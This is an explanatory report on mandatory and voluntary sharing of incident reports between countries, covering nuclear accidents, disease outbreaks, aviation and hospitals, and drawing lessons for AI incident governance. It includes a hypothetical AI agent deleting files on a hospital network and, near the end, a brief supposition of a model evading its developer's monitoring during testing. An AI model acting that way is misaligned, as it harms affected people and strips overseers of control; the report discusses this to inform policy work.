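# Mandatory and voluntary sharing of AI incident and misuse reports between countries

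## What is a cross-border incident report, and how is a reporting regime judged?

A cross-border incident report is an account of a harmful or dangerous event that reaches an authority outside the reporting organisation's country. Governments have long exchanged such reports about epidemics, nuclear accidents, air safety and money laundering, and they have recently begun to write reporting rules for artificial intelligence. Reporting is mandatory under some rules and voluntary under others.

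Suppose a company in country A runs an AI agent that maintains software for its customers. On 1 March the agent deletes configuration files on a hospital network in country B, and part of the network fails. The hospital's staff see the outage but don't know its cause. An engineer at the company finds the deletion in the agent's logs on 6 March. By 9 March the company's lawyers have concluded that country A's law requires a report, and the company files one on 20 March. An official in country A decides to inform country B and writes to a counterpart there on 3 April. Country B can now warn other hospitals that use the same agent.

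### The steps, and what drops out between them

The information in this example passes through five stages: detection, a judgement that the event is reportable, a domestic report to an authority with jurisdiction over the company, sharing with another country, and use by the recipient. It can stop at any stage.

Detecting AI failures is hard because the signs may be scattered among the developer, its cloud provider and the firms that build on its model. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, conclude that no single company sees all of them. Automated monitoring solves only part of this problem. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents.

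Losses further along are rarely counted, but inspectors at the US health department (HHS OIG) have counted them for hospitals. They identified harm events among Medicare patients and checked whether the hospitals had recorded them. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the hospitals had missed half, often because they applied narrow definitions of harm. A companion memorandum, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, followed the 94 events that hospitals did capture. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, and they reported 5. They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79. Since the hospitals had missed half of the events the inspectors identified, roughly 6% of all those events reached an outside body.

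Those figures, though small, bear on the choice between mandatory and voluntary reporting. Hospitals reported a third of the events that the rules covered and about a tenth of the rest, so the duty to report seems to have helped, although the covered events were probably also more serious. Voluntary reports still outnumbered mandatory ones because the rules covered so few events.

### Two choices, four combinations

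A report is mandatory if a law or treaty requires it, even if no one enforces the requirement. It is voluntary if the reporter may choose whether to make it, and reports made under a pledge or code with no legal penalty are still voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds a third category, citizen reporting, in which journalists, watchdogs and members of the public submit what they know. It argues that none of the three is adequate alone.

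Lawmakers face the choice between mandatory and voluntary twice, at the domestic report and again at onward sharing, and the answers need not match.

| Domestic report | Onward sharing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Mandatory | Doctors must notify health authorities of listed diseases. The International Health Regulations oblige governments to notify the World Health Organization of events that could become international emergencies. |
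| Mandatory | Voluntary | Developers of the most advanced AI models must report critical safety incidents to a California state office, which has no duty to tell a foreign government. |
| Voluntary | Mandatory | A pilot volunteers a report of a minor hazard to an EU country's aviation authority, which must then pass it to a central European repository. |
| Voluntary | Voluntary | A company chooses to tell its national cyber response team about an attack, and the team chooses to tell its counterparts abroad. |

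Many regimes called "mandatory" require only a domestic report. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is one example. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law sets no deadline for telling another country.

A domestic report can cross a border. An American company that sells an AI system in the European Union answers to authorities there as well as at home, and its report to the EU authorities counts as domestic because they have jurisdiction over the company. This gives the information a much shorter path to foreign authorities, but only in countries with both a reporting law and a market large enough to make foreign companies obey it.

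### Incidents, near misses and misuse reports

An incident is an event in which a system led to harm, or to a breach of security or control. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Usage varies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents, while the EU's legal definition of a serious incident is based mainly on harm that has happened.

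The distinction between near misses and harm matters because near misses are far more common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety events caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm. A regime that collects only reports of harm therefore misses most of the available warnings. Near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, and safety researchers broadly agree that these systems should not punish people who report themselves, since nobody was hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI.

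A misuse report describes what a person or group did, or tried to do, with an AI service, such as generating fake documents for fraud or asking a chatbot for help breaking into a computer system. Because it names or points to someone, it raises problems that a report about a software fault mostly does not.

Privacy is the most obvious concern. The CDC, the US public health agency, advises in its disease surveillance guidelines that agencies share personal health data only with authorised people. It warns that removing names may not be enough, since a few demographic details can identify someone in a small set of cases. Details in a chat log can also identify a user whose name has been removed. A misuse report may also be wrong. Someone who asks how ransomware works may be a criminal, a novelist or a security tester, and an accusation sent abroad can bring police to the home of a person who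 has no easy way to answer it. Investigators may need a court order to obtain the account's records, and a court may refuse evidence they gathered without one. A government may also hesitate to send reports to a country that punishes conduct that is lawful at home.

### Completeness and timeliness

One way to judge a regime is by its design. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists criteria for AI incident reporting that include an official channel, a legal duty, explicit coverage of near misses, formal arrangements for sharing, and published records of real cases since 2024. These criteria show which countries have built some kind of reporting system, but give little idea of how well it works. A country can also meet the sharing criterion without telling any other country anything, because sharing among its own institutions is enough.

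Completeness and timeliness measure performance. Completeness has two parts: the share of relevant events that organisations report, and how much of the needed information each report contains. For the share of events, the CDC uses a simple count. Let A be the real events that reach the system, B the reports that turn out not to describe a real event, and C the real events that nobody reports. Then:

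- completeness (the CDC's term is sensitivity) = A / (A + C)
- the share of reports that are genuine (predictive value positive) = A / (A + B)

A regime's reporting rate depends on which events count as relevant. The American hospitals reported 5 of the 15 captured events that they were legally required to report, or 33%, but only about 5% of all the harmful events they had captured. Under a regime with a high threshold, every required report can be made and a foreign government can still be unaware of most of what happened.

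The information in each report is easier to check, at least roughly. *Completeness and timeliness of notifiable disease reporting*, which compared laboratory and doctors' reports sent to a large US county, checked it by measuring the proportion of key fields that the reporter had filled in.

Timeliness is the time from an event, or from its discovery, to the moment a given recipient learns of it, so any measure of it should state both the starting point and the recipient. In the hospital network example, the company filed 11 days after deciding that it had a duty to report, which met a 15-day deadline if the deadline ran from that decision. The authority in country A learned of the damage 19 days after it happened, and country B learned of it after 33 days.

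The legal deadline for a report can differ widely from the time by which it would be useful. *Timeliness of notification systems for infectious diseases* (Swaan, van den Broek and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 48 studies, most of them of compulsory systems. Thirty-nine had a deadline fixed in advance. At least 80% of notifications arrived on time in 11 of those, and fewer than half did in 12. The reviewers also assessed whether notifications came fast enough to contain the particular disease, and no study met that standard. The review covered delays only as far as the national authority, so any time spent telling another country would add to the delay.

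### Estimating what nobody reported

Completeness is hard to measure because C depends on events that nobody reported. Researchers have to estimate C from outside the reporting system, and they have three main ways to do so.

The most direct method is an independent count, in which investigators look for incidents and then check how many of them are in the reporting system, as HHS OIG did. It is expensive and requires access to records that companies seldom share.

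Matching records takes fewer resources. Researchers take a list of known events compiled for another purpose and check how many were also reported. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents from public databases with the securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. Many of the omissions broke no rule, because securities law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors. The list is also incomplete, since the databases rely on media coverage and the matching excluded privately held developers.

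Capture-recapture, which biologists devised for counting animals, uses two incomplete lists to estimate what is missing from both. Suppose that a regulator holds reports of 30 AI incidents in a year, that insurers have paid claims on 20, and that 12 incidents appear on both lists. The regulator thus knows of 12 of the insurers' 20, or 60%. If the insurers' list is a fair sample of all incidents, the regulator knows of about 60% of those too, and the total is

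30 × 20 / 12 = 50.

The two lists together contain 38 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 12 on neither. With numbers this small, statisticians usually prefer Chapman's version of the formula, (31 × 21 / 13) − 1, which gives about 49 incidents in total.

The accuracy of the result depends on assumptions that *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study of drug side effects, sets out. Every entry must be a real case under the same definition. Both lists must cover the same period and place, and the population must be closed, with nobody entering or leaving. The researchers must recognise every case that appears on both lists. All cases must be equally easy to capture, and the lists must be independent, meaning that being on one does not change a case's chance of being on the other.

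Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If insurers tell their clients to notify the regulator, the overlap might be 16 incidents instead of 12. The estimated total then falls to about 38, and the regulator appears to know of 80% of incidents when the true share may be much lower.

Jacquinet, Denis and colleagues (2015), in *Legionnaires' disease*, estimated how complete reporting was in Wallonia, in southern Belgium, where doctors must notify the authorities of every case. They found 29 cases in the notifications, 40 in hospital records and 26 in both. Chapman's formula, which uses the overlap between two lists to estimate a total, gave 45 cases, so notification was about 65% complete. But the laboratory staff who supplied the hospital list also had a duty to notify cases, and the researchers accept that 65% may therefore be too high. The method also could not count patients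 whom no doctor had diagnosed. Both difficulties apply to AI incidents. The main public databases draw on news reports, so an incident in one is likely to be in another, and they all miss incidents that no engineer notices.

A legal duty to report is weak evidence that reports arrive. For diseases that the law requires doctors to report, estimates of the share of cases reported vary widely. Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues (2011), in *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006*, found that this share was below 50% for 49 of the 53 diseases they evaluated. For hepatitis A, *Underreporting of hepatitis A in non-endemic countries* gives a range from 4% to 97% across studies, with the highest shares where laboratories reported automatically or dedicated staff handled reporting.

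### Why the number of reports rises

The number of incident reports can rise because people use a system more, because each use is more likely to do harm, or because people are more likely to report the harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) separate these three factors in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. For example, if use doubles, harm per use falls by a quarter, and the share of incidents that people report rises from 20% to 40%, reports triple even though the system has become safer per use.

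In their own case study, for example, they searched one database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found two entries covering two cases for 2024, and twelve entries covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases for 2025. One of the new entries was based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users, and a single disclosure of that kind can outweigh all the other entries in the count.

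Reports can also rise because of defensive reporting, in which organisations file reports of little value to avoid punishment for not filing. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled banks that face fines for failing to report money laundering, and showed that excessive fines can produce more reports but less information, because investigators can no longer pick out the cases that matter. Pressure to report does not always have this effect. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led to more reports, and that the increase was not limited to poor ones.

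Distinguishing these explanations requires more than the number of reports. If harm is increasing, independent sources such as hospital admissions or insurance claims should show it too. Better reporting raises completeness and leaves the share of genuine reports roughly unchanged, while defensive reporting lowers that share. The CDC notes that even an incomplete system can show a trend if its completeness stays fairly constant, but this is hard to assume in the months after a new reporting law or a widely publicised accident.

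## Do governments warn each other when a treaty requires it?

Governments have two long-standing legal duties to warn each other of danger, one for nuclear accidents and one for disease outbreaks. The nuclear duty took its present form after the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, and the disease duty took its present form after China concealed the early spread of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in 2002 and 2003.

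### What the nuclear convention requires

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Some Swedish monitoring stations registered rising radiation on 27 April, but the alarm came only the next morning, when workers leaving the Forsmark power plant set off the detectors at its gate. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes the sequence of events. The plant's managers suspected their own reactors and sent home everyone they could spare. At 12.15 the news reached a defence institute that monitored the air for secret nuclear tests. The mix of radioactive substances in its Stockholm sample pointed to a reactor accident, and wind records showed the air had come from the Soviet Union. By about one o'clock the institute had ruled out every Swedish reactor and listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. At nine that evening a Moscow newsreader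 confirmed the accident in a statement of four sentences, Time reported.

Five months later, governments adopted the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, lists 132 countries as parties, including Russia and the United States.

The duty to notify applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country must "forthwith" notify the states that are or may be affected, along with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which passes the news on. It must also promptly send what it knows about the cause, the amount and type of material, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. Every party must keep a contact point available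 around the clock.

The Convention sets no radiation level at which an accident becomes significant and no deadline in hours, so the country where the accident happens decides both. That country "may" notify others of nuclear accidents below the threshold. A country can opt out of arbitration and of the International Court of Justice when it joins, and the Convention contains no penalties. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022) quotes the lawyer Carlton Stoiber's complaint about "weasel words" and questions whether the Soviet Union would have reported Chernobyl even under these rules. It also lists the loose wording among the reasons governments could agree so quickly.

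### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive fission product that does not occur naturally. Laboratories compared their readings through an informal network called the Ring of Five. World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release* describes an analysis that used more than 1,300 of these readings, from 176 stations in 29 countries. The researchers identified Mayak, a Russian complex in the southern Urals that reprocesses used nuclear fuel, as a likely source.

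No country has accepted responsibility for the 2017 ruthenium release. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) reports that the IAEA asked 43 member states in the region about the release, and none reported an event that could explain it. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, denied any incident at its sites. It argued that a release that large would have triggered alarms at its Mayak site, and that an independent laboratory had checked 250 workers there and found no sign of excess exposure. Russia's weather service, however, had found "extremely high pollution" with ruthenium in the southern Urals. The environmental group Bellona reports that the level at one station was 986 times that of the previous month.

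A Russian institute set up an international commission on the 2017 release of ruthenium-106, which met twice in 2018 and reached no joint conclusion. European regulators asked to take measurements on site but did not get permission, according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*.

Hopp and colleagues analysed an air filter that had been running in Vienna during the episode, along with four from before and after it. Those four contained ruthenium with its natural mix of isotopes, but the mix on the filter from the episode matched used fuel from a Russian-designed type of power reactor. Mayak routinely reprocesses such fuel. The match made a link to weapons production unlikely and strengthened the case against Mayak, but the paper appeared more than two and a half years after the cloud.

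Even if the ruthenium came from Mayak, it is not clear that Russia broke the Convention. AFP's *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017) reported an official French assessment that the concentrations in Europe posed no danger to health. It estimated the release at 100 to 300 terabecquerels, enough that the authorities would have acted to protect people nearby if it had happened in France. An accident can therefore be serious for people living near it and still fall below the threshold for telling other countries. The counterargument is that the duty also covers releases that *may* prove significant abroad, and the operators of a plant that has just lost that much material cannot be sure where the wind will take it.

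The European measurements did not reach everyone either. The IAEA put its compilation on a platform open only to registered users, and the campaign group WISE went to a Dutch court to get access to the data.

### Nuclear lessons that countries share by choice

Governments also exchange nuclear reports voluntarily, through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. The case for it became clear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when a valve stuck open and the instruments misled the operators about the cooling water. The same thing had already happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and at Beznau in Switzerland, where the operators had recognised the problem in time. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, the American regulator learned about Beznau only after the Three Mile Island accident. It had received a report on Davis-Besse, but no one was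 clearly responsible for warning other plants, and the lesson never reached Three Mile Island.

OECD countries approved the reporting system in 1981, and the IAEA extended it to its own members in 1983. Each country names authorised users, who submit reports, pass on other countries' reports and, according to the IAEA, meet regularly to discuss them. The Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) counted 258 reports for 2012 to 2014, and PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA international reporting system* gives 246 for the following three years. That is about 84 a year from the world's roughly 440 power reactors, or about one report per reactor every five years. Countries are evidently selecting which events to report, and these totals don't show how many useful ones they leave out.

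The voluntary system covers events that the Convention misses. The stuck valve at Beznau sent no radiation across a border, so no treaty would have required Switzerland to report it, even though Three Mile Island's operators needed that warning. Countries probably find such reports easier to share because they go to a restricted group of specialists and seldom require anyone to admit to harming a neighbour. The reports help prevent later accidents, but they can't replace an immediate warning while an accident is happening.

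### How the health rules decide what a country must report

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, leave less to a government's judgement. The current version dates from 2005 and took effect in 2007. Annex 2 gives national health officials a decision procedure.

A country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or influenza caused by a subtype new to humans. For certain other diseases, including cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must work through four questions to decide whether to notify WHO. The same applies to any other event that might matter internationally, even if its cause is unknown.

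- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if the answer to any two of these questions is yes. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause would normally count as both serious and unusual, so officials would have to report it before they knew whether it could spread.

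National officials have 48 hours to assess an event, then 24 hours from the end of that assessment to notify WHO. By the time the assessment ends, an outbreak may have been spreading for weeks. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, published in 2006, predicted that timeliness would depend more on local and regional health services than on the national step.

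WHO can act on news stories, laboratory findings and other unofficial reports without waiting for a government to notify it. It can ask the country concerned to verify them, and the government must reply within 24 hours. Other countries must also tell WHO within 24 hours if they notice a serious risk abroad, for example when a traveller arrives with a dangerous infection. If a government refuses to cooperate and the danger is serious enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries. However, WHO cannot punish the government, and it needs the government's consent to send in investigators.

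### How quickly outbreaks come to light

Most studies of timeliness use WHO's published outbreak bulletins. In *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, Chan and colleagues (2010) used bulletins from 1996 to 2009 to estimate when each outbreak began, when someone discovered it and when the public first heard about it. Discovery became 7.3% faster per year and public communication 6.2% faster. For discovery, this means roughly that an outbreak still undiscovered on a given day was about 7% more likely to be discovered that day than a similar one a year earlier. The revised Regulations cannot explain the whole improvement, since they took effect only in 2007. Internet access and better laboratories probably contributed.

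*Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* examined who first told the public about 398 outbreaks in the same period and found that governments had become quicker.

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg et al., 2016) extended the series to 347 outbreaks, 54% of them in Africa. Like all work of this kind, it includes an outbreak only if WHO eventually publishes a bulletin and researchers can date the start, so an outbreak that a government successfully hides does not count as a delay. The studies measure timeliness for known outbreaks and do not estimate what share of all outbreaks is reported.

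More recent figures separate detection from notification. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* covers 2017 to 2019.

| Year | Median days to detect an outbreak | Median days to notify |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 14 | 1 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 4 | 4 |

Across all three years, the slowest quarter of notifications took nine days or more. The Regulations allow three days for assessment and notification together, although that period starts when national officials learn of an event, which may be later than local detection. Faster detection and slower notification may be connected, because officials who catch an outbreak earlier have fewer confirmed facts and may wait for more before they write to WHO. Even so, detection time fell by much more than notification time rose. The median time to detection for vaccine-preventable diseases was 28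 days, which no deadline for governments could have shortened.

### The first reports of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019, the health authority in Wuhan, China, sent hospitals two urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day, from a statement on the authority's website and from ProMED, an outbreak-alert service that had picked up reports of the notices. On 1 January, WHO asked the Chinese government to verify the outbreak. The government replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit, and described 44 cases. On 20 January, Chinese officials publicly confirmed that the disease was spreading between people.

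The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, reconstructed these events in 2021. It credited doctors in Wuhan with noticing the unusual cases quickly, but concluded that the formal procedures for notification and declaring an emergency were much too slow. The Panel thought WHO could have declared an international emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days earlier than it did. It recommended letting WHO publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice.

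WHO therefore learned of the outbreak within about a day of the notices, but not through a formal notification. Information about how the disease spread was missing, and a deadline for the first message does little to make reports more complete.

### The 2024 amendments and the United States

Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024, partly in response to the pandemic, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. They create a new category of "pandemic emergency" for the gravest crises and keep the duty to notify within 24 hours. Resolve to Save Lives, a public health organisation, says they are meant to remove common barriers to detecting and reporting threats, such as weak coordination between parts of a government and limited access to information systems.

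Amendments to the Regulations bind every party that does not object by a deadline, whereas a treaty normally binds only countries that ratify it. Eleven of the 196 parties rejected these amendments, according to New Vision, so the earlier version still applies to them. The South Centre (2025), a research body of developing countries, attributes the rejections mainly to concerns about national sovereignty.

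The United States is among the eleven. It formally rejected the amendments in July 2025, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025). In January of that year, it had given the required one year's notice that it was leaving WHO. A country can be a party to the Regulations without being a WHO member, as are two of the 196 parties listed in WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). But the American officials who would send or receive notifications will probably have less routine contact with WHO than before.

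### Why governments stay silent, and what makes them speak

Reporting promptly can immediately hurt a country. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The Regulations tell countries to avoid unnecessary restrictions, but WHO cannot enforce that either. Nuclear accidents also raise questions of blame and compensation. After Chernobyl, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accused Western governments of trying to exploit the disaster politically. Some governments are silent only because nobody in the country has detected the problem yet.

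A simple calculation shows why the chance of discovery matters when a government does know. Suppose that disclosure would cost it an amount L in lost trade and reputation. If it conceals the event, other countries find out anyway with probability p, and it then suffers the same loss L plus an extra cost P for having hidden it. Looking only at its own costs, it does better to report when

p × (L + P) > L.

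If p is 90%, an extra cost of about 11% of L makes reporting the better choice. If p is 5%, the extra cost has to exceed 19 times L. The calculation leaves out the benefits of early help, and real governments may misjudge all three quantities. But it suggests why a treaty without penalties can still have some effect where concealment is likely to fail, and why even a strict treaty may have little effect where concealment is likely to succeed.

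Independent detection raises p. The networks that tracked the ruthenium grew out of earlier failures to warn, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has its own worldwide monitoring system. Under the Early Notification Convention, a party with no nuclear activities can ask the IAEA to study how to set up radiation monitoring if it borders a country with a nuclear programme that hasn't joined the Convention. In public health, unofficial reports and infected travellers can also reveal an outbreak, and WHO has the right to demand verification from the government, which must respond.

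The ruthenium case shows the limits of detection from abroad. Foreign scientists established that a release had occurred and roughly where it came from, but they could not inspect the site. The probability (p in the calculation) of detecting the cloud was close to one, but the probability of proving responsibility was much lower, and the extra penalty for denial seems to have been small.

### What carries over to AI

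AI incidents raise the same basic problem as the events these treaties cover. A company and its government may know of a danger that mostly threatens people abroad, and both may fear that a warning will damage a valuable industry. A threshold for mandatory warnings would be at least as hard to write. Nuclear regulators can measure a release in becquerels and still disagree about its significance abroad, and AI has no comparable unit for the severity of a failure.

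The greatest difference is what outsiders can observe. Radioactive material crosses a border whether or not anyone reports it, and a laboratory in another country can identify a virus from one infected traveller. Some AI incidents also leave evidence abroad. An agent that breaks into a foreign network leaves traces, and a fake video used for fraud may circulate in public. But the victims may be unable to tell which model was responsible, as in the earlier hospital example.

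Other events may leave no evidence outside the company. If a model evades its developer's monitoring during an internal test, or an intruder copies the model without using it, a foreign government has nothing to measure. It would also want to hear about these events before they lead to harm. For such events, p depends on whistleblowers, outside testers with access to the company's systems, and inspectors who can read its logs.

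Some researchers have proposed a duty for governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Such a duty would also depend on developers reliably reporting incidents to their own governments. Nuclear regulators license each reactor and can require its operator to report accidents. However strict an AI treaty is, a government may have nothing to pass on if no domestic law obliges its developers to report.

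## How much do compulsory and voluntary reports capture in aviation and medicines?

Aviation and medicines both have legally required and voluntary reporting. Airlines, pilots and engineers must report certain dangerous events and may report others. Drug companies must report suspected side effects, while doctors and patients in most countries can choose whether to. Decades of research on these two sectors provide the best available evidence on what each kind of reporting captures.

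### Notifying other countries of an air accident

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for accident investigation. When an aircraft crashes or very nearly crashes, the country where it happened must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's home country. For larger aircraft, it must also notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The notified countries may send representatives to the investigation. Investigators should circulate a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if they can. In the EU, investigators must also notify the European Commission and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (Poralla, 2026, *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting*).

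A crash is hard to conceal, so Annex 13 depends less on a government's candour than the nuclear and health treaties do. Warnings that come before a crash can more easily go unreported. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused an automated system on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly during a flight to Jakarta. The crew landed safely, but their report left out a persistent stall warning and the procedure they had used to regain control. The aircraft crashed on its next flight, killing all 189 people on board, and Indonesia's investigators listed the incomplete report among the contributing factors.

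Notification after the crash was quick. American investigators joined the inquiry because the aircraft was designed in the United States, and the US regulator sent airlines an emergency directive nine days after the crash. But the regulator did not ground the model, and four months later the same automated system brought down a second 737 MAX in Ethiopia.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, is meant to catch such warnings earlier. It requires reports of any listed event that may pose a significant risk to safety. The list includes near collisions, fuel problems, structural defects and crew members who become unable to work. Organisations must report these events, and so must individuals, including pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and ground handlers.

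A pilot has 72 hours after learning of an event to report it to the airline. The airline has 72 hours after learning of it to tell the national authority. The authority must send the report to the European Central Repository, a database open to every aviation safety authority in the EU, within 30 days of entering it in its own database. A report can therefore take 36 days, plus the time national staff need to enter it, to reach other countries without anyone missing a deadline. If an authority notices something that may require action in another EU country, it must forward the information as soon as possible.

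The rules cover European aircraft and airlines wherever they fly. If a Spanish airline's aircraft has a near collision over France and the airline reports it in Spain, the French authority can read the report in the repository. A body outside the EU must apply to the Commission, which decides case by case and should release only what the applicant needs.

Every airline and every national authority must also run a voluntary reporting system for events not on the list and for people with no duty to report. Airlines must pass on any voluntary reports that may reveal a safety risk, and these go into the same repository as the mandatory ones.

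The law protects people who report. National databases may not contain their names or addresses, and nobody may use the reports to assign blame. If a government learns of an unintended violation only through a report, it must not prosecute anyone for it, although national criminal law can override this. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or gross negligence, and it does not stop an injured passenger from suing. Aviation specialists call this balance "just culture". Someone who has a duty to report an event and deliberately does not can lose it, so the protection also gives people a reason to report.

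The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) describes three problems under an earlier EU directive, adopted in 2003. To hide identities, governments removed so much detail from their reports that national authorities and EASA could not see crucial facts. Some governments withheld reports because they feared that others would use them to compare safety records for commercial purposes. Countries also disagreed about which events to report. The present law requires officials to remove less, mainly personal details, and gives safety authorities full access to the rest.

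### What the European numbers show

Reporting has grown much faster than air traffic. According to EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025), the repository received 15 reports per 1,000 airport movements in 2016, 20 in 2019 and 35 in 2024. EASA treats the rise as a sign of a healthier safety culture, since an airline that reports more small problems is probably paying more attention to them.

The new law probably contributed, but the figures can't isolate the effect of the duty to report, because the same law also introduced legal protection, standard data fields and a requirement to have voluntary reporting systems. The largest jump in the rate, from 20 to 30 between 2019 and 2020, came mostly from the pandemic rather than the law, because traffic fell much more sharply than reports did. The rate also doesn't measure the share of reportable events that get reported, since nobody knows how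 many took place.

Many of the reports lack information that the law requires. The repository gained about 690,000 records in 2023 and 2024. National authorities must give each record a risk score, but 41% had none and another 13% were marked as pending. One country accounted for 83,512 of the 87,391 pending scores. The scores help analysts find the dangerous events among hundreds of thousands of minor ones, so missing or pending scores from one country can make a hazard harder for all the others to spot.

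### The American voluntary system

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines' pilots. In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, funded the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and asked NASA to run it. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists the system's four principles: it is voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

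Anyone involved in aviation can send NASA a report without their employer's agreement. An analyst removes details that could identify the reporter. The FAA may not use the report to punish its author, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, provided that they sent the report within ten days and the violation was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and came after five years without another violation. The FAA can still put the violation on record.

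These terms give people a selfish reason to report, and reporting has grown from an average of about 400 reports a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 the monthly figure was usually above 10,000, and the total had passed 2.3 million. NASA has used these reports to issue more than 8,150 alerts to organisations able to fix a problem, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

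The immunity is likely to affect which events people report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude gains legal protection by filing, but a mechanic who notices a badly designed tool has nothing to gain. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, and mechanics sent 260. The gap has many possible causes, including how many people do each job, and these counts are not enough to separate them.

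NASA publishes selected ASRS reports in a free online database, so a regulator in Kenya or Brazil can search them without asking permission. These reports are partial accounts with the names removed, and the regulator may not be able to contact the person who wrote one. The European repository gives authorities inside the EU much more information than the ASRS database does, but it gives outsiders much less.

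A fall in reports can be as ambiguous as a rise. When reports to a programme for American charter operators declined in 2025, its organisers offered explanations including the season, better training and safer flying, but also warned that staff might have stopped taking part. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, thought a drop in participation was more likely because the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month.

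### What pilots leave out

Haslbeck, Schmidt-Moll and Schubert (2015), in *Pilots' Willingness to Report Aviation Incidents*, tried to estimate directly how many incidents go unreported. An anonymous questionnaire asked 86 pilots from one airline how many events of each of 35 kinds they had experienced in the past year, and how many they had reported. The table leaves out events that the crew had fully dealt with, because pilots disagreed widely about which of these to count.

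| Event | Number experienced | Share not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Passing too close to another aircraft | 12 | 25% |
| Near miss on the ground | 9 | 33% |
| Weather problems in flight | 70 | 81% |
| Fatigue, illness or stress | 338 | 96% |
| Landing from an unstable approach | 32 | 97% |
| Wrong take-off data or calculation | 25 | 100% |

The events at the top and bottom of the table differ in who else could see them. Air traffic controllers notice when two aircraft come too close, and a pilot who stays silent may have to explain why. Often only the crew knows that they were exhausted or had entered the wrong figures. The events also differed in severity and in the reporting rules that applied, so it is a guess that visibility explains the difference in reporting. The sample was also small and came from one airline, and the answers relied on memory.

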